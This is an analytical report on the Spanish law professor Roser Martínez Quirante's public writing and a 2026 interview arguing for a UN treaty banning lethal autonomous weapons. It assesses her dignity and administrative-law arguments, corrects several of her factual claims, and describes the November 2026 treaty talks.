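# Roser Martínez Quirante's public commentary on killer robots in Spanish and Catalan

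## Who she is and what record her public statements have left

Roser Martínez Quirante is a professor of administrative law at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) who campaigns for an international treaty to ban weapons that kill without human control. Her public statements on the subject, made in Spanish and Catalan between 2018 and 2026, consist of a book, several chapters, a magazine article and an interview with RTVE, Spain's public broadcaster. She wrote most of the texts with Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez, a specialist in risk analysis. Both teach at the UAB's school of security studies.

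### What she wants banned

Campaigners and newspapers call the weapons "killer robots" (*robots asesinos* in Spanish, *robots assassins* in Catalan), while lawyers and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, described them to the UN Human Rights Council in *Informe del Relator Especial sobre las ejecuciones extrajudiciales, sumarias o arbitrarias* (2013) as systems that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. He had their use in peacetime in mind as well as in war. An ordinary military drone does not meet his definition because a pilot chooses the target and fires, but the same aircraft would meet it if software did both.

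Martínez Quirante's demand is hard to pin down. In *El lado oscuro de la Inteligencia artificial*, a 2020 article for the Catalan magazine IDEES, she and Rodríguez call for a multilateral treaty against what they term a genocidal type of weapon, one that selects and eliminates targets without meaningful human control. One paragraph later they want to ban "the lethal uses of AI", which could include a program that only lists targets for an officer to approve. Further on they speak of a total ban or a moratorium, as if either would do. The treaty against weapons without human control is the fairest version to hold them to, because it is the one they say they press for at the UN.

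Much then depends on "meaningful human control", the wider campaign's term for a person making an informed judgement at the critical steps of an attack. In IDEES, she and her co-author ask for such control in "at least some" of those steps, and name choosing the target or cancelling the order. Read literally, that would permit a weapon that picks its own victims as long as an operator can call it off. Elsewhere in the article they set a stricter standard, that a killing is arbitrary unless it rests on an informed decision and on human judgement. Giving an operator three seconds to press a cancel button would hardly meet that standard, although it would satisfy the earlier passage.

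States argue over such wording in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that already restricts incendiary weapons and bans blinding lasers. In their 2021 chapter *Ante el abismo de la inteligencia Artificial*, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez counted the lack of a definition among the biggest legal difficulties. Morales (2026) reported in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* that states reached a preliminary agreement on a definition only in September 2026. Two months later, they had still not decided to open negotiations, according to Europa Press' *La ONU negocia contrarreloj la apertura de negociaciones* (2026).

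### Gun law and Geneva

According to IDEES, Martínez Quirante has taught administrative law since 2002 and has belonged to the UAB's School of Prevention and Integral Security since it was founded in 2004. Her courses have included security law and the regulation of firearms in the United States and Europe. She has also coordinated a group that runs teaching and research on security with the University of Massachusetts Lowell.

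Administrative law, her field, governs how public authorities use the powers that the law gives them, the gravest of which is the power to use force on people. In IDEES, she and Rodríguez argue that autonomous weapons violate administrative law as well as the laws of war, because the monopoly of legitimate violence lies with the state. Administrative lawyers also ask who may exercise the powers of tax inspectors and police officers, and whether that person may pass them on to someone or something else. Her firearms teaching has also influenced her forecast about private citizens with small lethal drones, which draws on the right to bear arms in the American constitution.

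She makes her case at the UN as a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics that seeks limits on robotic weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded it in 2009. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigning organisations that includes ICRAC, formed in 2012 and went public in London the following spring. Asaro summarised the two groups' shared position for the Spanish magazine La Marea in *Una máquina no debería poder decidir si una persona vive o muere* ("A machine should not be able to decide whether a person lives or dies", 2024). He warned that police forces and border guards would adopt the weapons, and that authoritarian governments would use them on their own populations.

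This circle appears often in Martínez Quirante's work. The IDEES article cites Sharkey and Sparrow as authorities, and the notes to the prologue of her 2018 book cite Asaro, Sharkey and Heyns. Part of her contribution to the campaign has therefore been to bring an argument developed largely in English to readers of Spanish and Catalan. That is useful work, but it also means that her agreement with ICRAC's founders is not independent confirmation of the argument.

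Requena (2026), in *Roser Martínez*, introduces her as a "delegate" at the United Nations for the conventional weapons treaty. This most likely means that she attends as a campaigner, without a vote, rather than as a member of the Spanish government's delegation. Organisations outside government also send people to the Geneva meetings, where they may speak and lobby while the states decide. In the IDEES article, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez say that they work at the UN as members of ICRAC, and in their 2021 chapter the word "delegates" appears next to their membership of ICRAC and Stop Killer Robots.

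### The interview of June 2026

Searches for this report found only one interview with her. One search each of La Vanguardia, El País, TV3 and Catalunya Ràdio found nothing, which is weak evidence that she never spoke to them. Recorded talks or her university's news pages may well contain more of her commentary.

Pilar Requena of RTVE interviewed her in Toledo on 29 June 2026, at "Allies and Threats", a seminar on security and defence organised by the Association of European Journalists. Portugal's public broadcaster, RTP, published a translation the same afternoon as *Os dados são o novo petróleo da guerra* (2026). Both broadcasters took their headline from her remark that data are the new oil of war, of drones, algorithms and artificial intelligence.

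She had compared data to oil before applying the comparison to the battlefield in 2026. Six years earlier, in IDEES, she and Rodríguez wrote that the trade in data had overtaken the trade in oil and that data had become the most valuable raw material on the planet. They were writing about ordinary people who give companies their data, which a military programme may later use against them.

Requena first asked how far the revolution in military AI would go. Martínez Quirante answered that she saw no limits, because development would be continuous, and that the task was therefore to write rules. She said that governments, armed forces, police and the systems' operators can act freely only where rules set limits on what they do. She also called technology a good thing and praised two Spanish companies with defence business, Indra and GTD, as at the forefront of the market.

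Her tone here is very different from her tone in IDEES, where she and Rodríguez dismissed the claim that states research such weapons only for national defence as a "subterfuge" for getting them first. Her view of the industry may have softened, or she may have adjusted her emphasis because she was speaking at a defence seminar, to a journalist who had asked about technology. One interview isn't enough to tell which.

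Interviews are an imperfect record of a person's views because other people shape them. Here, Requena chose the questions and an editor chose the headline. The sentence closest to the campaign's message, that she worries about lethal autonomous weapons ending up making decisions independently of human beings, is from the journalist's introduction, so it is a summary and not a quotation. The interview does establish a date, a setting and a few positions that she was willing to state aloud without a co-author.

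### Books, chapters and a magazine

The written record starts in September 2018, when the Asturian publisher Ediciones Trea brought out *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas*, by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez, with the subtitle "A new challenge for the United Nations". The publisher placed it in a series of essays, which suggests it was aimed at educated general readers, though the footnotes seem written for colleagues. The prologue begins with tanks, ships, combat aircraft and submarines that can track, identify and attack without a human controller. It then summarizes the debate, including moral and legal objections, technical doubts, and the worry that the combat algorithms of different weapons, with no information about one another, would interact in ways nobody could predict.

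She then wrote a chapter for a yearbook covering 2019 and 2020. The publisher printed some of the chapter's main claims in large type in the margin, as magazines do, so it was probably meant for people interested in international affairs and not only scholars.

The IDEES article is the only one of the texts clearly written for a general audience. Rodríguez Álvarez dates it to issue 48, May 2020, in a footnote to a later article of his own. It starts with algorithms that decide on mortgages and university places, then moves on to Alexa, a face-ageing app that was popular at the time and the "computer says no" sketch from the British comedy *Little Britain*. It gets to weapons only when it is nearly half over. By then the reader has met machines that refuse a loan, and machines that choose "who lives and who dies" feel like the next step. This is effective popular writing, but the article has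 no footnotes. It mentions Heyns, Sparrow and the American roboticist Ronald Arkin by surname without citing a particular work, and a reader who doubts a figure has little to check it against.

IDEES also published the text in Catalan, under the title *El costat fosc de la intel·ligència artificial*, by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez. The Catalan is probably the original. The Spanish version contains a Catalan *d'IA* where Spanish needs *de IA*, and several of its sentences read like a hurried translation. An argument that depends on the exact choice of a Spanish word in that article would therefore be weak.

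The 2021 chapters are for specialists. *Ante el abismo* is co-written and fully footnoted. Martínez Quirante wrote *La nueva huida del derecho administrativo a través de la Inteligencia Artificial* alone, for an academic book published in Mexico, and in it she sets out to raise the alarm about weapons that select and eliminate targets without human control. The "flight from administrative law" in her title is an old complaint among Spanish jurists about the state moving its business into private-law bodies to escape the controls on public power. She extends the complaint to machines, and lists "delegation" among her keywords. In the printed chapter she also distinguishes two kinds of AI for her fellow lawyers. One applies logic through algorithms modelled on rational human thought. The other uses neural networks, which go on learning, so their decisions may change over time and an official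 who authorises such a system cannot be sure what it will decide.

This solo chapter helps identify Martínez Quirante's own views, because her joint texts with Rodríguez Álvarez do not show who wrote which line. Credit for the joint arguments belongs to both, and IDEES presents him as one of the promoters of Stop Killer Robots in Spain. In the abstract of her chapter, she objects that these weapons disregard the rational, cooperative and intuitive dimension of human decisions. Almost the same sentence appears in the IDEES article of the year before, so she either wrote it for that article or agreed with it enough to reuse it.

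### Readers and students

It is hard to say how many people her commentary has reached. The little evidence there is comes from two final-year theses she supervised. In *Pot la intel·ligència artificial vèncer a la COVID-19?*, Barberà Moreno (2020) recalls meeting her and a colleague, Dr Ballbé, in the second year of the degree and learning from them that law was more than old texts about outdated situations. Barberà Moreno adds that ten years earlier, talk of committees and conferences on killer robots would have sounded like a new film saga. Cuesta Guiu (2021) examines bias in AI and lethal autonomous weapons from a legal point of view in *El biaix de la IA i els LAWS des d'una perspectiva jurídica*, a 75-page thesis for the law faculty.

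Barberà Moreno's tribute sounds sincere, and the two theses together suggest that Martínez Quirante brings the topic into her teaching. They aren't evidence that she reaches the public, because students have to attend, they write acknowledgements knowing that their supervisor will read them, and two theses are a tiny, non-random sample. The footnote that dates the IDEES article is no better as evidence of reach, since the person citing it is her co-author. Sales of the book, readership of the article or mentions in parliamentary debates would be much better evidence.

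The campaign's vocabulary, at least, has spread. Europa Press and Morales, writing in the newspaper Público, both used *robots asesinos* in their headlines in the autumn of 2026. But the phrase translates the coalition's English name, and campaigners in many countries have spent more than a decade spreading it, so it is impossible to tell from the headlines how much Martínez Quirante contributed.

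## Why she says a machine must not decide who dies

Martínez Quirante gives two kinds of reason for keeping machines out of the decision to kill. One is the principle that a machine only simulates thought, so it cannot grasp what a life is worth. The other is a set of factual claims that software is biased, makes mistakes and cannot explain its decisions. Better software would weaken the factual claims but not the principle. The 2020 IDEES article mixes the two, so a reader has to separate them to see how much of the case depends on each.

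### From a refused loan to a killing

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez discuss loans first, then personal data, then weapons. This order helps lay readers, because few people have encountered a weapon that picks its own targets, but many have been turned down by a bank without learning why. It also obscures how different the two tasks are. A bank's program scores a form that the applicant filled in, whereas a weapon must determine from sensor data whether a distant figure is a soldier, who may be trying to deceive it. Bad lending software is therefore only weak evidence about weapons. The best reason to treat killing differently is that nobody can reverse it. Martínez Quirante emphasized this more in her solo chapter of 2021, where she worried most about public decisions with irreversible consequences.

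In the "computer says no" sketch, a bored clerk types in a customer's request, looks at the screen and refuses it. The IDEES article uses the line to illustrate how responsibility is lost when institutions automate. The sketch is a better illustration than the article acknowledges, because a person sits between the computer and the customer and does nothing. Anyone who wants to make weapons safe by putting a human at the screen has to explain why that human would not behave like the clerk.

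The phrase "licence to kill" (*licencia para matar*, or *llicència per matar* in Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez's Catalan) is familiar from James Bond. To an administrative lawyer, a licence is also permission that an authority can grant or refuse, so the phrase draws attention to whoever authorises the robot. Martínez Quirante used it in that legal sense in 2021, for a power that only the state holds, in war and in exceptional circumstances. But Bond has a will of his own, and the IDEES article also compares the machine to an executioner and describes weapons that could become independent of their creators. This language suggests that the machine has intentions, while the argument of principle depends on it having none.

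### Three myths about machines

In the middle of the article, the authors call three beliefs myths: that machines can be ethical if someone codes them well, that they decide more fairly than people, and that they are more reliable. Rodríguez Álvarez probably deserves most of the credit for this part. He alone signed the chapter on the myths in Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez's *Towards a New AI Race* (2019), an English book based on their Spanish one of 2018. She later credited the myths to him.

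His 2019 version of the myth about ethics was broader. He objected to people treating machines as if they were human, citing Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017. In IDEES, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez answer a narrower version, arguing that a program can have at most the ethics of whoever coded it and that, because it is a simulation, it cannot understand the value of a human life or feel respect or compassion.

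If they are right, a machine is not a moral agent, meaning that it cannot be responsible for doing right or wrong. It could still stay within limits that people set, just as a lift will not move while its doors are open. The roboticist Ronald Arkin wanted little more than this when he proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended attack against the laws of war and block the unlawful ones. To rule out Arkin's robot, the authors also need the premise that whoever decides on a killing must understand what is lost, which they add later when they discuss dignity.

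They reject the belief that machines are fairer, saying that programs inherit the outlook of the white men who design them. Bias can also come from data, since a program that learns from past lending decisions will learn any discrimination in them, whoever builds it. Rodríguez Álvarez had made the point better in 2019, when he cited a Federal Reserve finding that living in a poor or mostly minority district predicted a low credit score. He also cited a test by the American Civil Liberties Union in which Amazon's facial recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, a disproportionate number of them Black or Latino, with police photographs.

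The authors add that it is irresponsible to let a program operate freely if nobody can reconstruct how it reached a decision. People cannot always explain their choices either, but a court can question an officer and punish a lie. Researchers may find ways to make programs easier to inspect, so this objection, like the one about bias, could weaken over time.

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez accept that AI may be more reliable than people in very specific analyses, though never in general. This concession matters more than they seem to notice, because a weapon doesn't need general intelligence to be useful. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles does one specific job, and its defenders would say the exception for specific analyses covers it.

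### The 95% figure

As evidence that machines are unreliable, Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez write in their article that a British organisation used freedom of information law to show that only 5% of the identifications made by police facial recognition at a carnival in Camden were correct, an average error of 95%. In their book of the previous year, they quote ICRAC's Noel Sharkey on the findings of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. According to that account, 95% was the average error for British police use of the software, and only 2% of identifications were correct at the Notting Hill carnival. The article therefore applied the national average to a single event and put that event in the wrong part of London.

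The number is also easy to misread. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted by the police. The system finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 150 others. About 5% of its 158 alerts are right, yet it has wrongly flagged only about 0.15% of the 99,990 innocent people. Most of the alerts are wrong because innocent people outnumber wanted ones by almost ten thousand to one. If 1,000 people in the crowd were wanted and the software performed just as well on each face, it would find 800 of them and wrongly flag about 149 others, so 84% of its alerts would be right.

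So a 95% error does not mean the software misreads 95 faces in every 100. For a weapon, though, the share of wrong alerts is the right thing to worry about. A weapon that fired at everyone it flagged in the crowd with 10 wanted people would kill 150 innocent people along with 8 targets. This supports the authors' fear of autonomous weapons better than their claim about reliability, which is a comparison, because there is no count of the innocent people officers would have stopped if they had relied on their own eyes.

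The 95% figure is also out of date, and repeating it today as a description of the technology would mislead readers. The Metropolitan Police report that their live cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised roughly 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false. That is under 1% of alerts, compared with 98% at Notting Hill. Operators can reduce false alerts by requiring a closer match, but they then miss more wanted people, and the count of false alerts doesn't include those misses. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which fits the authors' worry about bias, although ten cases are too few to settle it.

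Several other examples in the article are inaccurate. Cathy O'Neil's story about teacher evaluations happened in Washington, D.C., not in Washington state, as the authors write. The school district there dismissed teachers partly because of a score calculated from their pupils' test results. The authors also attribute FaceApp to Facebook, but it came from a Russian developer.

Their story about a Facebook program that invented a language its creators could not understand is also misleading. In 2017, Facebook researchers trained programs to bargain with each other and rewarded them for good deals, but not for keeping to normal English. The programs drifted into a repetitive shorthand, and the researchers changed the training to prevent it. This is a fair warning about giving a machine a badly chosen goal, but it is not evidence that the machine was out of its makers' control.

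### Automation bias

The authors' point about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it, still holds after these corrections. They credit the theory to Sharkey, but psychologists, among them Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, were already studying it in the 1990s, for example in aircraft cockpits. Sharkey later applied it to weapons.

If people trust machines too readily, a weapon that asks for permission to fire may be almost as dangerous as one that does not. An operator who has approved forty correct targets in a row is unlikely to look hard at the next one. More accurate machines would make this worse in one respect, since the more often a system is right, the less reason its operator has to check. Automation bias is therefore the one factual argument in the article that improved accuracy doesn't simply weaken. It also counts against the authors'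 minimum demand for human control in only some steps of an attack.

In his foreword to Martínez-Quirante and Rodríguez-Álvarez's book, Sharkey pointed out that a "human in the loop" could mean someone who programs a weapon for a mission, someone who presses a button to activate it, or someone who deliberates about whether a target is legitimate before attacking. Only the last would meet the standard of informed human judgement that she and Rodríguez-Álvarez set when they write about dignity.

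### Dignity

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez write that in war, the right to life means a right not to be killed arbitrarily, inexplicably or inhumanely, or as collateral damage. They insist on human judgement because they think only a human decision fully recognises the value of a life and the importance of its loss. The argument against ethical machines depends on this premise. They also suggest that dignity ranks above life, since a civilised society may carry out legal executions but may not violate a prisoner's dignity.

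The phrase "as collateral damage" makes the claim too broad. The laws of war permit an attack that will incidentally kill civilians if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military gain. If every such death violated the right to life, human pilots would violate it too, and the objection would apply to modern war in general.

The authors take their idea of dignity from Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, and through him from Immanuel Kant, who held that people have a worth beyond any price and that nobody may use them merely as a means. On this view, everyone has a right to be treated as a unique and complete human being, above all when their life is at stake. A victim might want to appeal to the executioner's humanity, but a machine would have none to appeal to.

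That picture is moving, but it does not distinguish autonomous weapons from many others. A soldier under artillery fire cannot plead with a gunner twenty kilometres away. The better argument is that some person has at least thought about this attack and these victims, even if the victims cannot reach that person. Martínez Quirante comes close to it in 2021, when she says that human control should apply to overall strategy, the planning of an operation and the specific use of force.

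In her solo texts she also uses a German case that IDEES leaves out. A 2005 law allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court annulled the law in 2006 because it treated the passengers as objects, part of the aircraft. The ruling supports her view well that saving more lives does not justify everything, but it gives less support to a ban on machines, because a human pilot would have fired the missile. The court also did not rule out shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board, and enemy soldiers resemble those attackers more than the passengers.

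The authors take from the philosopher Robert Sparrow the claim that people must maintain an interpersonal relationship with each other even in war. Their example is the First World War, when soldiers in opposing trenches arranged truces without words or orders. On quiet stretches of the front, gunners shelled the same spot at the same hour so that the other side could keep clear and would return the favour. The authors argue that such restraint made war more humane, and that it stops when the fighters are drones.

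The notes to her 2019 chapter cite Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who explained these truces with little appeal to compassion. The same units faced each other for weeks, so each could respond in kind to restraint or shelling. Axelrod had studied this logic in tournaments between computer programs, won by a very short program that cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move. Machines can evidently keep a truce of that kind. But the soldiers kept theirs even though their generals wanted more fighting, and no army would buy a weapon that might do the same.

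### Arkin's objection

Ronald Arkin argues that well-designed robots could avoid civilian casualties better than human soldiers do. A soldier who fears for his life may shoot at an uncertain figure in a doorway. An army can risk losing a robot, so the robot can wait until the figure is clearly armed. It would also feel no anger at the death of a comrade and take no revenge on a village. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez report these advantages and say that they "could be true". On her own, Martínez Quirante went further in 2021 and called them real advantages that nobody should dismiss. In her 2019 chapter she also admits that people in war have sometimes shown very little humanity.

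She answers that a ban would be right even if the weapons did better on a cost-benefit calculation. This position is clear, and she deserves credit for acknowledging that the principled choice may not always save the most lives. But her dignity argument concerns the people a machine would kill, and she does not discuss those it might save. If Arkin is right, a robot would spare some civilians whom a frightened soldier would kill. Those civilians have dignity too, and it would be little comfort to them that a human made the mistake.

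She also has factual replies, including that many people have refused to press the button that would have killed others, though IDEES names none of them. The best-known case is probably Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. Such cases show that human judgement can prevent a disaster, but the same freedom allows soldiers to commit massacres, and she doesn't estimate how often each happens.

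She also replies that what happened in Yemen, Iraq and Pakistan has already shown how tragic an algorithm's decision can be without human judgement. She cites no particular incident, and in the notorious American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan, people flew the aircraft and fired the missiles by remote control.

Sharkey gives a stronger answer in his foreword. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to build Arkin's robot. He also warned that if states spent heavily on it and it then failed to obey the laws of war, they might change the laws to fit the weapon, as he says happened with aerial bombing and submarines. AI has advanced enormously since then, which weakens his first point, but better software does not remove the second, because it depends on how governments behave.

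Martínez Quirante could also develop her remark that nobody should give artificial beings the power to decide who the enemy is, inside or outside the state. Arkin imagines a government that wants to obey the law. A government that wanted to massacre its own citizens would need thousands of soldiers to agree, and some would refuse. With autonomous weapons, it would need far fewer people. This is a reason to value human disobedience even if machines are accurate and human soldiers make more mistakes.

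Her most distinctive argument comes from administrative law. A discretionary power allows a choice between several lawful options, and Martínez Quirante holds that the state may not delegate the discretionary power to kill to an algorithm. Part of her reasoning is that such choices require intuition, which she says machines can imitate but never have. This part is weak, because in 2019 she cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's warning that people should not always trust their intuition, and the passage on intuition in her 2021 chapter omits it.

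The argument works better without intuition. If the law reserves a decision for a minister, even a brilliant adviser may not make it, because the public must know who answers for it. A court cannot usefully punish a robot, and the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer could each blame the others. Her first answer in the 2026 interview, as RTP translated it, also relied on legal limits rather than dignity. This legal objection would still apply to more accurate machines. However, a parliament could remove much of it by authorising the weapons and naming an officer who answers for every death. She would then have to rely on dignity or the constitution.

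## Her warnings of an arms race and of lethal drones in private hands

In their 2020 IDEES article, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez also warn that states have begun an arms race in autonomous weapons, and that small lethal drones will pass from armies to private citizens. They call the drones the most disturbing danger of all. These predictions can now be compared with six years of events.

### Why nobody wants to be second

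Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez blame the arms race on a gap in the law. No clear rule forbids a weapon that picks its own targets, so states are free to develop one, and most of the powerful ones say their research is for defence. Their argument implies that a rival, unable to check whether the research is defensive, starts its own programme, which then alarms the first state. They want a multilateral treaty to break this cycle, and limits on how far work on national defence can feed into weapons meant to kill people. Such limits would be difficult to set, because software that tracks an incoming rocket has much in common with software that tracks a car.

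The gap in the law is narrower than they suggest. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members to review new weapons before using them. But no rule specifically requires a person to choose the target.

Their account also mixes two motives, and a treaty would work much better against one than the other. A state that only fears coming second would give up the weapon if it could be sure its rivals had too, so good inspections might be enough. But the authors also suspect that talk of defence is a pretext for getting the weapons first. A state with that aim has a reason to sign the treaty and then cheat, so inspectors would have to catch it and other states would have to punish it.

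### Nuclear simulations and a banker's remark

The authors' evidence for an arms race is poor because hardly any of it concerns autonomous weapons. They write that China carried out around 200 laboratory experiments simulating a nuclear explosion between 2014 and 2018, and the United States 50. The South China Morning Post reported the same numbers in May 2018, but it counted the Chinese experiments from September 2014 to December 2017 and the American ones from 2012 to 2017. With the right dates the contrast is greater, at about 60 a year in China and about ten in the United States.

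Such experiments let scientists study a warhead's physics without setting off a bomb. China has more to learn from them because it exploded only 45 nuclear devices before it stopped testing in 1996, while the United States had exploded more than a thousand. The gap may therefore reflect China's effort to catch up as much as an arms race. It is not evidence of whether a person or a program will choose the targets.

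The authors add that China has opted for AI-equipped nuclear warheads that limit the damage around a specific target. This example does involve AI, but steering a warhead accurately is a different task from choosing its target.

Michael Hartnett, an investment strategist at Bank of America, called the trade war of 2018 the first stage of a new arms race. He meant a contest for technological superiority, of which weapons were only one part, and he listed AI and robotics alongside quantum computing, hypersonic aircraft and cybersecurity.

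The economic forecasts are even less relevant. The authors say the International Monetary Fund predicts that China will gradually overtake the United States in the years to 2050, and they expect its economy, military strength and influence to be greater by around 2032. The IMF's regular forecasts look only about five years ahead, so someone probably extrapolated from them. Which economy is larger also depends on the measure. Adjusted for local prices, China's was already larger when the authors wrote. At market exchange rates, it fell from about three quarters the size of the American economy in 2021 to less than two thirds in 2024.

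All this shows that the two countries are rivals, but evidence of a race in autonomous weapons would have to show that each builds them faster because the other does. Some such evidence appeared after the authors wrote. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the American deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and said it was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers. But "autonomous" could mean only that a machine steered itself, and Pentagon policy still required human judgement over the use of force.

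Ukraine is a clearer example of the competition they feared, though the main cause there is not a lack of law. Both armies jam the radio links between the enemy's drones and their pilots. Jamming doesn't stop a drone that can finish its attack without a link, so when one side improves its jamming, the other has a reason to hand more of the attack to software. Their list of the advantages that supporters claim for the weapons includes reaching a target when communications fail. Under a treaty, an army would have to agree to give up that advantage in the middle of a war.

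### Guns, pocket drones and the Second Amendment

The warning about private drones is more original than the one about an arms race. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez write that the Geneva talks concentrate on large weapons of war, while the real danger is small autonomous drones, which they call microLAWS, that any citizen might own for private security. They expect the technology to spread from armies to police and civil protection services, and then to individuals who feel that the state cannot keep them safe. They also warn that thousands of such drones might react to one another unpredictably.

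Other campaigners had already imagined tiny killer drones. In 2017 the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risks, showed diplomats in Geneva a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which unknown attackers use such drones to murder students and politicians. Martínez Quirante instead describes a law-abiding citizen who claims a right to own one.

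This idea comes from her earlier work on firearms. In 2002 she published *Armas: ¿libertad americana o prevención europea?* ("Arms: American freedom or European prevention?"). In the European approach, the state decides beforehand who may have a gun and for what purpose, whereas the American approach starts from the citizen's right, protected by the Second Amendment, and requires the state to justify each limit. In their 2019 book in English, she and Rodríguez Álvarez feared a worldwide "extension of the Second Amendment", and in IDEES they ask for "preventive" regulation, which recalls "prevención" in her 2002 title.

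However, they overstate American law when they write that the amendment lets citizens have any weapon they consider necessary, including automatic and military ones. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence but accepted bans on "dangerous and unusual weapons". Since 1986, federal law has barred civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns. A 2018 law also forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation authority has approved it.

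Yet *Heller* also contains a better argument for her view than the one she makes. The Court asked whether law-abiding people commonly use a type of weapon for lawful purposes. Legislatures therefore have a good reason to regulate armed drones early, because if a million households bought them first, the owners could say that the drones were in common use, and a ban would then be harder to defend.

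An older case, *Katko v. Briney* (1971), would also support her warning. The owners of an empty farmhouse in Iowa had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door, and it badly injured a trespasser's leg. The state's supreme court ruled for the trespasser, holding that owners may not do through a device what they could not lawfully do in person. A drone that guarded a house and shot intruders would raise much the same problem.

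The worldwide part of the prediction is weaker. Very few countries have a constitutional right to bear arms, and an American court ruling would not create one in Spain. Smuggling is a more plausible way for lethal drones to spread. Mexico has strict gun laws, but its criminals get many of their weapons from American shops.

### What armies and armed groups already use

AI-assisted weapons fall between remotely piloted drones and fully autonomous weapons. Their software suggests the target or guides the last part of the flight, but a person still decides whom to attack.

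The IDEES article blurs these differences by giving Reaper, Taranis and Iron Dome as examples of large autonomous weapons. Pilots fly the American Reaper by remote control, Taranis was a British test aircraft that never entered service, and Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets, not people. News reports can be just as imprecise. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes of the growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. But many of the drones in those wars have a pilot.

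Many Ukrainian and Russian attack drones are remotely piloted, and a growing number are AI-assisted. Typically the pilot locks on to a vehicle on a video screen, and the software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the link over the last few hundred metres. There is less evidence of full autonomy. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some cases but not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The most famous possible case is from Libya, where UN investigators reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters the year before. The investigators said the drones could attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that one had killed anybody in that mode.

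AI that picks targets for people to approve is better documented. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, this was a grim example of the automation bias that Martínez Quirante warned about. A treaty limited to lethal autonomous weapons, which fire by themselves, would not cover Lavender, because by that account people approved the attacks and pilots carried them out.

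Armed drones have spread beyond armies. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and Mexican drug cartels have since used drones to bomb rivals, soldiers and villages. But in these well-known cases people piloted the drones, and the users were insurgents and criminals rather than householders with a licence. She predicted that drones would move from soldiers to civilians, but these aircraft began as toys and camera platforms, which armed groups and then armies adapted. That makes part of her fear more realistic, since the public can already buy the aircraft and would need only the explosive and the targeting software. The situation she described, in which citizens have a legal right to lethal autonomous drones, remains hypothetical.

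### The treaty talks in November 2026

Most governments share at least some of these worries. The UN General Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first one by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, while China and Israel abstained, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The 2025 text mentions both dangers Martínez Quirante warns of, an emerging arms race and the spread of the weapons to "non-State actors", as Stop Killer Robots reported in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The committee backed it by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. A month later the full Assembly adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN's record of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).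 In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These resolutions are not binding. The talks that could produce a binding text take place under the CCW, where all 128 member states must agree. Even the definition they reached in September 2026 came with red lines for particular systems but no general ban, as Jaff (2026) explained in *UN einigen sich auf Definition von »Killerrobotern«*.

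In October, 50 states called for formal negotiations. An Irish-led plan would have given experts 25 days of meetings in 2027 to draft a protocol, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting. By the middle of the review conference in November, the campaign had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

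Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark words that states have not accepted. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning it still contained the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three the text required states only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. Løvold writes for Lex International, an organisation that wants a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

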